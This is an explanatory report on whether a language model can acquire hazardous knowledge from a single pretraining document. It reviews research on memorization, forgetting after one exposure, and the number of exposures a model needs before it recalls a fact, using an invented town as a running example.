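# Can a Language Model Acquire Hazardous Knowledge from a Single Training Document?

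## What it means for a model to acquire knowledge from one document

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and a small share of it is dangerous, such as technical material that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. One common safeguard is filtering, in which the developer automatically scores documents before pretraining and removes the ones that look hazardous.

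Pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). Even a filter that catches 99.9% of the hazardous ones misses one in every thousand. If a single hazardous document gets through, the developer has to judge whether the finished model knows what was in it.

If one document is enough for a model to acquire hazardous knowledge, even a very good filter leaves the developer dependent on methods applied after pretraining, such as unlearning and refusal training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, whether or not it knows the answer. If one document teaches very little, an imperfect filter may still keep a model from learning a subject. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*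 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need more extensive filtering.

### How a document enters a model

During pretraining the model takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole passage. That number is minute, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum:

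log P(passage) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The sum is negative and rises towards zero as the model learns the passage. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. To raise the sum, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to raise the log-probability, and how strongly a small change would raise it. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, which completes one update.

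Each training update averages the gradients from a batch of many text sequences, so no document gets its own update. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model, using batches of 2,048 sequences in some runs and 128 in others. In the larger batch, a document that fills one sequence contributes roughly 1/2,000 of the averaged gradient. Below, "exposure" means one update on a batch that includes a given passage or text stating a given fact.

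An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Language models are often trained for only about one epoch. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. Filtering had shrunk the data, so the filtered models needed slightly more than one epoch to reach that total, and some documents were used twice. A 1,000-token leaflet included once would make up about one part in 550 million of such a run.

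Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It updates the model in the same way as pretraining, but each document is a much larger share of the training data, and far less unrelated text follows it. A result about one fine-tuning document therefore does not directly apply to one pretraining document. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by resuming pretraining from saved intermediate versions of OLMo and mixing the planted passages into the original data.

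### Four senses of "acquire"

A training update slightly changes the model's parameters and stores no separate copy of the text. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's outputs what it learned, and they differ in what they look for.

As an example, an invented leaflet about an invented town contains the sentence "Settlers founded Orlebeck in 1683", a remark that the town mill opened forty years later, and a recipe for Orlebeck plum bread. The recipe calls for a rye dough that rests for nine hours under a damp cloth and bakes under a clay lid. A model trains on the leaflet once during pretraining.

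The weakest form of knowledge a model could gain from a document is recognition, meaning that it gives the text a higher probability than a comparable text it has not seen. Suppose that after "Settlers founded Orlebeck in" the model gave 1683 a probability of 0.001 before the update and 0.004 after it, treating the year as one token. The log-probability has risen from about −6.9 to about −5.5, which is easy to measure, yet the model would still complete the sentence with 1683 only four times in a thousand. The recipe could show the same pattern, with "nine hours" slightly more probable than "seven hours" and neither likely to appear. Tests of this kind are called membership inference. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a common refinement in which the tester subtracts the score that a second, reference model gives the same text,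 so that predictable prose is not mistaken for prose the model has seen.

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a long passage of training text word for word. Here the model would have to continue the leaflet from its opening words without error, including the date and recipe. This gets harder as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and samples its output at random, it reproduces a fifty-token passage in full in only about 0.5% of attempts. Researchers call it extraction when they get a model to output training text that they can check against the training data. Xiong and colleagues also describe a stricter notion, k-eidetic memorization, in which some prompt can elicit a string that occurs in at most k training examples. The leaflet is the case of k = 1.

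A third sense is recall of a fact when the question uses different words from the document. The model answers 1683 when someone asks how old Orlebeck is or when its first settlers arrived, and it gives the recipe's resting time on request. Chang and colleagues separate this from memorization by testing each planted passage with both its exact sentences and paraphrases of them. A harder test requires the model to combine several sentences of the passage. For Orlebeck, that would mean working out that the mill opened in 1723, a year that appears nowhere in the leaflet. All the tests measure the log-probability of a short target phrase, so a better score on a paraphrase shows that learning has spread beyond the exact wording, but not that the model would give the right answer if asked.

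The most demanding sense of acquiring knowledge is being able to use it. A model that can use the recipe can help a cook scale the quantities for a smaller oven, find a substitute for the clay lid, and work out why the loaf came out dense. The founding date has simpler uses, such as planning the town's 350th anniversary for 2033. Using knowledge from the leaflet also requires much that the leaflet does not contain, including general knowledge of baking and the ability to reason through several steps, so a model that fails at this level may still have learned something from the leaflet.

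A model can recite a paragraph but fail a reworded question about it, or answer the question without being able to recite the paragraph. Evidence that a model has acquired knowledge in one sense therefore needs separate support before it counts for another. A developer worried about privacy or copyright may care most about verbatim memorization, while recall and use matter more when the concern is weapons.

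Whichever definition a researcher picks, they must still show that the model's knowledge came from the document in question. A correct answer about a real town might come from any of many web pages. The cleanest test, which Xiong and colleagues list as counterfactual memorization, compares a model trained with the document to one trained without it. Retraining a model for every document would take far too much compute, so researchers train a few models that each omit a whole subset of the data. Using documents with invented facts takes less compute and also isolates the source, since no other page could have supplied those facts.

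### Three readings of "single document"

To someone building a filter, a document is one file in the dataset, such as a saved web page or a paper. The filter keeps or removes each file, and a miss is one file that it kept but should have removed.

Training depends on how many times the model is exposed to a text, which can easily differ from the number of documents containing it. A second epoch exposes the model to the same file again. A long file may fill several sequences and repeat its main point in each. If ten websites have copied the Orlebeck leaflet, the dataset contains ten files, and the model may see the passage ten times unless somebody removes the copies. Many developers try to do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate sequences before training to reduce memorization.

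A historian or an intelligence analyst would instead count independent sources. A second writer who found the date 1683 in the town charter would add a source for it, but ten bloggers who reworded the leaflet would not, however many files and exposures resulted.

Chang and colleagues presented some invented passages once, some ten times in identical form, and some repeatedly in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between presentations. Because every passage had a single origin, a claim that a model "learned from one document" could describe any of the three arrangements, but only the first tests a single exposure.

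A whole document can also be too large a unit of analysis. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English documents that quoted a little of it. Hazardous text could also sit in a few lines of an otherwise harmless page, where a filter that judges whole documents may overlook it. However, GPT-2 learned French from many such passages, so this case is not evidence that a model can learn from a single one.

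### What counts as hazardous knowledge

In this report, knowledge is hazardous if it would materially help someone cause serious harm. Documents convey some kinds of knowledge better than others. An isolated fact is a single statement, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. A procedure is an ordered set of steps with quantities and conditions, such as the whole recipe. Tacit skill is the ability a baker gains through practice and the recipe leaves out, such as telling by feel when dough has rested long enough.

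*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge further. Some of it is bodily, like the muscle memory for handling a pipette, and a language model can do little about that. Some consists of small adjustments to a protocol that people could describe but seldom write down. Some emerges only from combining expertise in several fields. A single document matters most for the unwritten adjustments, because a model could learn them once someone writes them down.

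OpenAI's tests suggest that models can acquire some knowledge that people usually get from hands-on experience or contacts in the field. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on unpublished multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without either. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert with a doctorate, but none exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%. Answering such questions is still very different from doing laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that this literature has always distinguished between access to information and operational skill.

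Many facts are also dual-use, useful for both medicine and weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe filtering experiments at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They treat it as an open question how far a developer can remove only the harmful part of such knowledge.

### Why researchers test proxies

Almost nobody publishes experiments on dangerous knowledge, because a public test containing real weapons information would help attackers. Researchers instead measure proxy knowledge, which is safer knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind.

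The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers aimed for knowledge more hazardous than textbook science but less hazardous than working instructions. They chose knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and they removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

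According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Developers continue to use the benchmark in this limited role. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), the benchmark measures recall of hazardous knowledge, and the model scores 71% on the chemistry questions.

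Those percentages can overstate what a model knows, because some questions can be answered without the relevant knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They therefore built two stricter versions. One drops questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other keeps 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model never sees the options together.

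Even a clean WMDP score reflects a model's knowledge of a whole field, which it learns from thousands of documents. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from any one of them.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show a measurable signal on actual dangerous capabilities. Models of that size can learn some medicine, and licensing exams can test what they learn. Medicine also borders on biology, which the researchers wanted to preserve, so removing medical knowledge poses much the same problem as removing weapons-related biology from a useful scientific model. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, uses the same proxy with models of up to about one billion parameters, and cautions that its trends may not extend to hazardous capabilities or to larger models.

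Invented facts like those of Chang and colleagues give the tightest control for the single-document question, because the experimenter knows exactly how often the model has been trained on them. Outsiders seldom have that information about commercial models. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing the details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. However, invented facts are somewhat less realistic. Orlebeck has no connection to anything else in the training data, whereas a model trained on a real hazardous document would usually have already learned much of the surrounding science.

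## What a single exposure changes inside a model

A single exposure to a text slightly raises the log-probability the model assigns to it. The gain builds over a few dozen updates, then mostly fades as the model trains on other text. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with at most 13 billion parameters. Researchers have since repeated parts of them with real documents and complete training recipes, though usually in smaller models.

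### The first fifty updates

The gain takes time to build because of momentum. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes, follows a running average of recent gradients. At a common setting, each update keeps 90% of the old average and takes the other 10% from the new gradient. The gradient from a batch containing the Orlebeck leaflet therefore keeps changing the parameters while the model trains on later batches, but its effect shrinks by a tenth at each update. After 50 updates, the effect is about half a percent of its initial strength (0.9^50).

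In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) observed the delay in a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that they retrained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. At nine points in the run, they replaced a whole batch with fresh text and then tracked the loss on that text, which is its negative log-probability averaged over tokens. The loss fell at once but reached its lowest point only about 25 updates later. They suspect that momentum caused the delay. This is consistent with the 90% momentum setting, at which the optimizer applies about 93% of a gradient's total contribution to the weights within 25 updates.

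An update also changes the model's predictions on text outside the batch, because all its predictions depend on the same parameters. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a "priming" effect, in which a model that has learned a new text starts applying it in unrelated contexts. In tests with 1,320 texts, the probability of a text's key words before training predicted how strong the effect was afterwards.

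### Planting invented passages in OLMo

Chang and colleagues followed this rise and fall in the most detail. They used GPT-4 to write 120 fictional passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. They assigned 40 passages to each of three conditions: a single exposure, ten identical copies or ten paraphrases.

Each passage came with 15 probes, which are sentences missing their final phrase, called the target. Five are exact sentences from the passage, five are paraphrases with the same targets, and five combine statements. In one exact sentence, about political reform on Mars, the target is "Zorgon's leadership".

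The researchers used OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved after training on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They also restored the optimizer's state so that training continued much as it had in the original run. They did the planting during the first 1,000 steps (a step is one update), then continued ordinary training for 1,500 more.

To allow for momentum, they looked for the highest log-probability of the target within 50 steps of each exposure and treated it as the peak. They defined two measures from it. Effectivity is the size of the jump from one exposure:

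effectivity = log P(target) at the peak − log P(target) just before the exposure

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = [log P(target) t steps after the last peak − log P(target) before the first exposure] ÷ [log P(target) at the last peak − log P(target) before the first exposure]

It equals 1 at the last peak and 0 once the model has lost everything it gained.

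Log-probability jumped after every exposure on all three kinds of probe. The jump was largest for the exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the probes that combine statements. Ten identical copies produced a larger total gain than ten paraphrases, but the model lost that gain faster, and the two conditions had reached similar levels by the end of the measurements. Training on paraphrases almost eliminated the difference between the exact and the reworded probes.

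The models gained more from the first exposure to a passage than from any later one, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. The gain did not clearly differ between a model that had already trained on 170 billion tokens and one that had trained on 1.5 trillion. Chang and colleagues infer that training on more data increases a model's knowledge mainly because the model is exposed to more facts, more often, and not because it gets better at learning each one.

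### How quickly the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points fell close to a straight line. They call this a power law, although a straight line on that plot is strictly a logarithmic decline:

retainability(t₂) − retainability(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The table gives its value for both ten-exposure conditions. "Early", "middle" and "late" refer to the three starting points, and the last column comes from runs with 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048.

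| Planted text | Probe | 7B early | 7B middle | 7B late | 1B middle | 7B middle, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Exact sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Identical copies | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Identical copies | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Paraphrased copies | Exact sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
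| Paraphrased copies | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrased copies | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

In most runs with full-size batches, the ability to combine statements grows most slowly but also fades most slowly. In the larger model, knowledge from paraphrased copies generally outlasts knowledge from identical ones, but the smaller model does not show this advantage at its middle starting point. Forgetting tends to be slower at the late starting point because the learning rate, which scales the size of each parameter change, is lower by then. When the researchers held the learning rate constant, forgetting was no longer slower overall at the late starting point.

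Chang and colleagues estimate that, for exact sentences from identical copies in the middle 7B model, the gain reaches zero at 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits their figures. In base 10, 11.02 is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps of roughly 4.2 million tokens each. With natural logarithms, it would be about 61,000 tokens, far less than a single batch.

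With a decay constant of 0.25 and a zero point of 25,000 steps, the line becomes:

retainability(t) ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 ÷ t)

This leaves 60% of the gain after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. In the Orlebeck example, one exposure raised the probability of "1683" from 0.001 to 0.004. If the same line applied there, the probability would fall to about 0.0023 after 100 steps, 0.0016 after 1,000 and 0.00115 after 10,000. The 10,000-step figures are extrapolations, because the researchers measured forgetting over only about 1,500 steps. Applying the line to the leaflet is also uncertain, because they give decay constants only for passages planted ten times, not once.

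### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues derive a "learnability threshold" from the zero points. If the interval between exposures to a fact is longer than the model takes to lose the previous gain, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. If the interval is shorter, each exposure starts from a slightly higher probability than the one before, until the model begins to produce the fact. This would explain why models know popular facts so much better than obscure ones.

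The threshold remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not check what the models would write. They also warn that the true threshold may differ from their fitted zero points, partly because it could depend on how many related facts the training data contain. This matters for a real hazardous document because the scientific literature usually contains many related documents.

A document that appears only once has no later exposure to reinforce it, so its trace depends on how much training follows. The fitted lines are too uncertain to show precisely how late in training a passage must appear to leave a trace at the end. For the 7B model with full-size batches, they reach zero after anywhere from about 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the starting point, the probe and the way the passage was repeated. If the line reached zero after 105 billion tokens, nothing would remain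 of a passage in the 550-billion-token runs of O'Brien and colleagues unless it fell in roughly the last fifth of training.

Batch size adds more uncertainty. With small batches, the gain from each exposure was generally larger but faded faster, and the zero point in the example above dropped from 105 billion to 2.8 billion tokens. Much of this 37-fold drop comes from small batches containing one-sixteenth as many tokens, and the zero point measured in training steps fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. The small-batch runs also started with a fresh optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable.

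*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model trained to retrieve web pages by generating their identifiers. Larger batches produced a larger initial gain, but the gain faded at the same rate for all batch sizes. The best predictor of forgetting was the cumulative learning rate, the sum of the learning rates of all updates since the last exposure. The model had forgotten half of its training pairs by the time this sum reached about 0.42, which would take 4,200 updates at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. Counting only steps or tokens may therefore miss much of what determines how long a model retains what it learned from an exposure.

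### The trace of one real document

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured single exposures directly, using real documents. They reran the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. This stage follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and runs for 50 billion tokens, while the learning rate falls steadily to zero. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. For comparison, they used a model already released by OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the additions.

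The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers had searched the earlier training data for these documents and removed any with a verbatim overlap of 40 words or more. At the end of the stage, one exposure had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its unused partner. In 85.4% of pairs, the document the model had trained on gained more than its partner.

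A gain of 0.0221 multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.022. If the gain averaged this much across the Orlebeck leaflet's 1,000 tokens, these small increases would multiply, making the whole text about four billion times as probable as before. But a year's probability of 0.001 would rise only to about 0.00102. Recognition can draw on all of a document's tokens, so it can improve much more than recall, which depends on only a few.

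Even recognition was unreliable for individual documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the researchers identified only 3.8% of the used ones, even with the ideal comparison model. A more elaborate score raised this to 8.8%. The change in probability varied so much between documents that the average gain was rarely detectable in a single document.

Banaei and colleagues also checked the model every 1,000 updates. Their first measurement came about 500 updates after the exposure on average, so they missed the true peak. The gain fell to 68% of that first value 1,000 to 2,000 updates after the exposure, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. If the line from the worked example also starts at 500 steps, it gives 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of those ranges. The figures are surprisingly close, given that the line comes from ten exposures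 in a 7-billion-parameter model and their measurements come from single exposures in a much smaller one. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the batch sizes and learning rates also differed.

The timing of an exposure made little difference to the final gain. Documents from the first 4,000 updates had a first measured gain of 0.0843 per token, of which 21% remained at the end. Documents placed after update 20,000 had a first measured gain of 0.0217, because the learning rate was low by then, but 82% of it remained. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Lowering the learning rate on a different schedule could make the final gains unequal.

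After mid-training, the researchers applied the developer's full post-training recipe, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant. About 89% of the average gain survived. However, the gains of individual documents before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the documents with the largest gains before post-training often did not have the largest gains afterwards.

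Two side results suggest that the effect of training on one document is narrow and easy to confuse with the effects of other documents. In a small comparison, the researchers trained the model on the LaTeX source of scientific papers and tested it on text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers. Only about 35% of the gain carried over. Papers the model had never trained on gained 0.0421 per token, because the researchers had added so many other papers to the training data. Direct exposure to a paper contributed only 0.0232 beyond that shared effect.

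Other recent measurements show even faster forgetting. In the retrained model of Bordt and Pawelczyk, the loss on each swapped-in batch returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it, although a remaining gain as small as 0.02 would be hard to see on their curves. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and found that the trace of data used once mostly disappeared within 1 to 5 billion tokens. The rate was the same whether they measured it after 20 billion or 500 billion tokens of training.

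Forgetting is sometimes temporary. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses models could reproduce during training. Some addresses that a model had forgotten became extractable again when later training data contained overlapping strings of tokens.

### Why fine-tuning suggests much faster learning

Fine-tuning results can make a single exposure seem sufficient. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The loss dropped abruptly from about 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the start of the third. They first suspected a software bug, but other developers had seen the same pattern with different code.

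Researchers tested whether the model was remembering individual questions by varying the learning rate within each epoch and keeping the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss was lower on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate than on those it had first seen at a low one. This is hard to explain unless the model had learned something specific about each question the first time. Loss on unseen questions rose for a while because the model had become overconfident.

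The companion runs in Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?* reproduced the staircase-shaped loss curve with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 5,000 coding examples. With 15,000 examples used once each, the sudden drops disappeared. Repeating the data shows that the model remembers earlier examples, because in a single pass it never sees the same example again.

These runs used batches of eight examples, so each example supplied about an eighth of the gradient, compared with roughly 1/2,000 in OLMo's pretraining batches. Each example was also repeated after only 625 updates. Even the forgetting line from the worked example would leave about 40% of the original gain at that point. A document seen early in pretraining may be followed by more than 100,000 updates on other text, with no second exposure.

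Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested recognition and recall separately. He trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. In the recognition test, a model passed if it gave a sentence from the training set a lower loss than an unseen one. Almost all the models scored very highly after a single exposure. They did nearly as well when the unseen sentence paraphrased the training sentence or differed from it by only one word, such as "duty" for "obligation".

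Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave each model the first half of a sentence and compared its most likely continuation with the real second half. After one exposure, the models were far from perfect overall, though BLOOM-7B1 completed some sentences without error. Those sentences tended to be shorter than the others, but the model had not assigned them higher probabilities before training. After two exposures, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well, and after three, most models were nearly perfect.

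He then trained one of the models, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on news text and tested its memory of the original sentences during this training. Recall fell steeply within about the first ten updates and more slowly after that. Recognition declined much less than recall, and a few sentences were still recalled almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. The model had seen the sentences three times before this training, so the test does not show that a memory from one exposure can last that long.

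Comparing Orhan's results with those of Banaei and colleagues gives an idea of how much the training setting matters. Banaei and colleagues also compared documents by raw log-probability, with no second model to correct for difficulty. A document that the model had trained on once scored higher than a random unused one only 51.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Orhan had adjusted the learning rate and batch size for the best possible memory, used short sentences, and tested recognition straight after training. His results show how much a model can absorb from one exposure under favourable conditions, which pretraining does not offer.

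He checked whether his models' long pretraining explained the results by testing a version of GPT-J that he had trained from scratch on only 143 million tokens. It behaved in much the same way, which suggests that the ability to learn quickly appears early in training. But the test used batches of only 16 short sequences, so the difference in setting remains.

### Larger models and methods for learning in one pass

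Larger models seem to gain more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found when they compared models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports the same trend for random 100-bit strings, which have no grammar or meaning for a larger model to exploit. The models also memorized faster as training went on. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. They counted a string as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

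This seems to conflict with the finding that language models gain no more per exposure late in pretraining than early on. The training task may explain the difference, because a model trained on random strings can learn only how to memorize, whereas ordinary text mostly rewards learning general patterns. By the end of training, the model could also no longer reproduce the old strings, because the new ones had displaced them. Whether much larger language models develop a similar skill is still an open question, so it is unclear how far these small-model results apply to the best current systems.

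Some researchers are trying to make models learn from text in one pass. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters that update some of their weights as they read. After one such update on a new fact, the model answered questions about the fact no better than if it had never read it. In another test, the model had only the last 2,000 tokens of a long document in context but had updated its weights on the whole document. The updates recovered none of the accuracy lost by not having the rest in context.

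After 20 passes over 30 facts at a high learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model recalled all of them when the prompt used the original wording, but only half when the prompt was rephrased. When it was given the facts in the prompt instead of being trained on them, it got 83% right.

*Autolearn* (2026), another method for adding the content of new documents to a model's weights, trained a model for three epochs on questions and answers about the text. Accuracy rose to 54% on one question that the original model almost never answered correctly, but reached only 6% on another. The model also lost some of its earlier knowledge. Because these methods rewrite or repeat the material, their successes are weak evidence of what a model learns from a raw document that appears once in pretraining.

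A falling loss is also weak evidence that a model has learned usable facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents for 100 epochs. Its loss fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed. In their wider comparison of models, the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about a subject was how often the subject's name had appeared in the original pretraining data. The models learned little about subjects with rare names and soon lost what they did learn. A hazardous document about a familiar subject might therefore teach a model more usable knowledge than a leaflet about Orlebeck would, even if the model trained on each only once.

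## How recall of a fact depends on the number of exposures

One exposure usually raises the probability of a fact only slightly, and most of that gain fades. To judge how much a missed document matters, a developer also needs to know how many exposures it takes before a model answers correctly. Researchers plot the share of facts a model recalls against the number of times it trained on each one. In the small models for which good curves exist, facts mixed into web text usually need between ten and a few hundred exposures before the model recalls them. Some tests show gains after a single exposure, but their questions repeat the training text.

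### The first curves

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2023) was the first broad study of this relationship. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear in only a few documents. For each of thousands of trivia questions, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on about 366 billion tokens, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so gradual that the researchers expected models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer such questions well.

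A count of documents is only a rough count of exposures. A page can mention both Orlebeck and 1683 without saying that settlers founded the town in that year. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that this overcounting may be why studies of natural text find slower learning than studies with invented facts. Popular facts could also be easier to guess. To test whether the documents themselves mattered, Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal.

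Allen-Zhu and Li got exact counts by inventing the facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2025), they trained models on biographies of imaginary people and measured how much knowledge a model could store in total. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a birth month takes about 3.6 of them.)

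These figures describe models filled to capacity. A model with plenty of spare capacity can learn a fact in fewer than 1,000 exposures. But the training data contained little besides the facts to be learned, very unlike the web. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text "junk" (biographies of so many other people that each appeared too rarely to learn), the amount the model stored from the useful eighth after 100 exposures fell about twentyfold.

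### Invented facts in web text

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent curve of recall against number of exposures. Lu and Zhang invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and divided them into nine groups whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. A program wrote a new biography for each appearance, putting six sentences in random order and choosing one of five stock wordings for each sentence. The test prompt was the start of one of these sentences, such as a person's name followed by "was born in". A fact counted as recalled if the model's top prediction was the first token of the right answer.

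In the web-text version, Lu and Zhang mixed the biographies of 20,000 people into a collection of educational web pages and trained a model with 42.5 million parameters on the resulting 1 billion tokens. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

The same architecture learned much faster when it trained on biographies alone, recalling on average about half of the facts for people who appeared one, two, four or eight times. It had nothing else to learn, and the run lasted only about 2,000 updates, compared with about 30,500 in the web-text version. Four evenly spaced exposures would therefore be about 500 updates apart in the short run and 7,600 in the long one, leaving far more time for forgetting in the long run. Curves from purely synthetic data probably make rare facts look much easier to learn than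 they are in pretraining.

Even the web-text version made recall easier in some ways. A biography of about 60 tokens made up roughly 1/500 of a batch, a far larger share than it would have in a large pretraining run. Biographies also made up 7.2% of the training text, so the model had a lot of practice with this kind of fact. The prompts used wording from the training data, so the test did not measure whether the model could answer a reworded question.

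Lu and Zhang's own interest was in low-precision training, which saves computation by doing much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. To compare the two, they defined an "exposure multiplier":

exposure multiplier = exposures the 4-bit model needs to reach a given recall ÷ exposures the 16-bit model needs to reach the same recall

On average across recall levels from 20% to 80%, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures in web text and 1.32 times as many on biographies alone. Part of the difference came from using 4-bit arithmetic during the test, but the ratios were still 1.30 and 1.26 when both models were tested in 16-bit arithmetic.

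The overall losses of the 4-bit and 16-bit models differed by only about 2% in web text and 0.5% on biographies alone. Much of the difference between the models is hard to see in the loss because every token counts equally, so common facts dominate. In the biography-only data, half of the tokens that stated an attribute belonged to people who appeared 256 times, whose attributes both models recalled well. For people who appeared one to four times, the 4-bit model gave a typical correct token only about half the probability that the 16-bit model did. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ noticeably in how well they recall facts about rare subjects, including hazardous ones.

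Gaber and colleagues measured another curve while studying whether models share knowledge between languages. Their model had 360 million parameters and trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, including invented facts such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." Each fact appeared in a range of texts about 20 tokens long, including advertisements and forum replies. The researchers tested the model with new four-choice questions about the facts. As exposures increased, accuracy in English rose from 34% to 96%, climbing steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelling off near 1,000.

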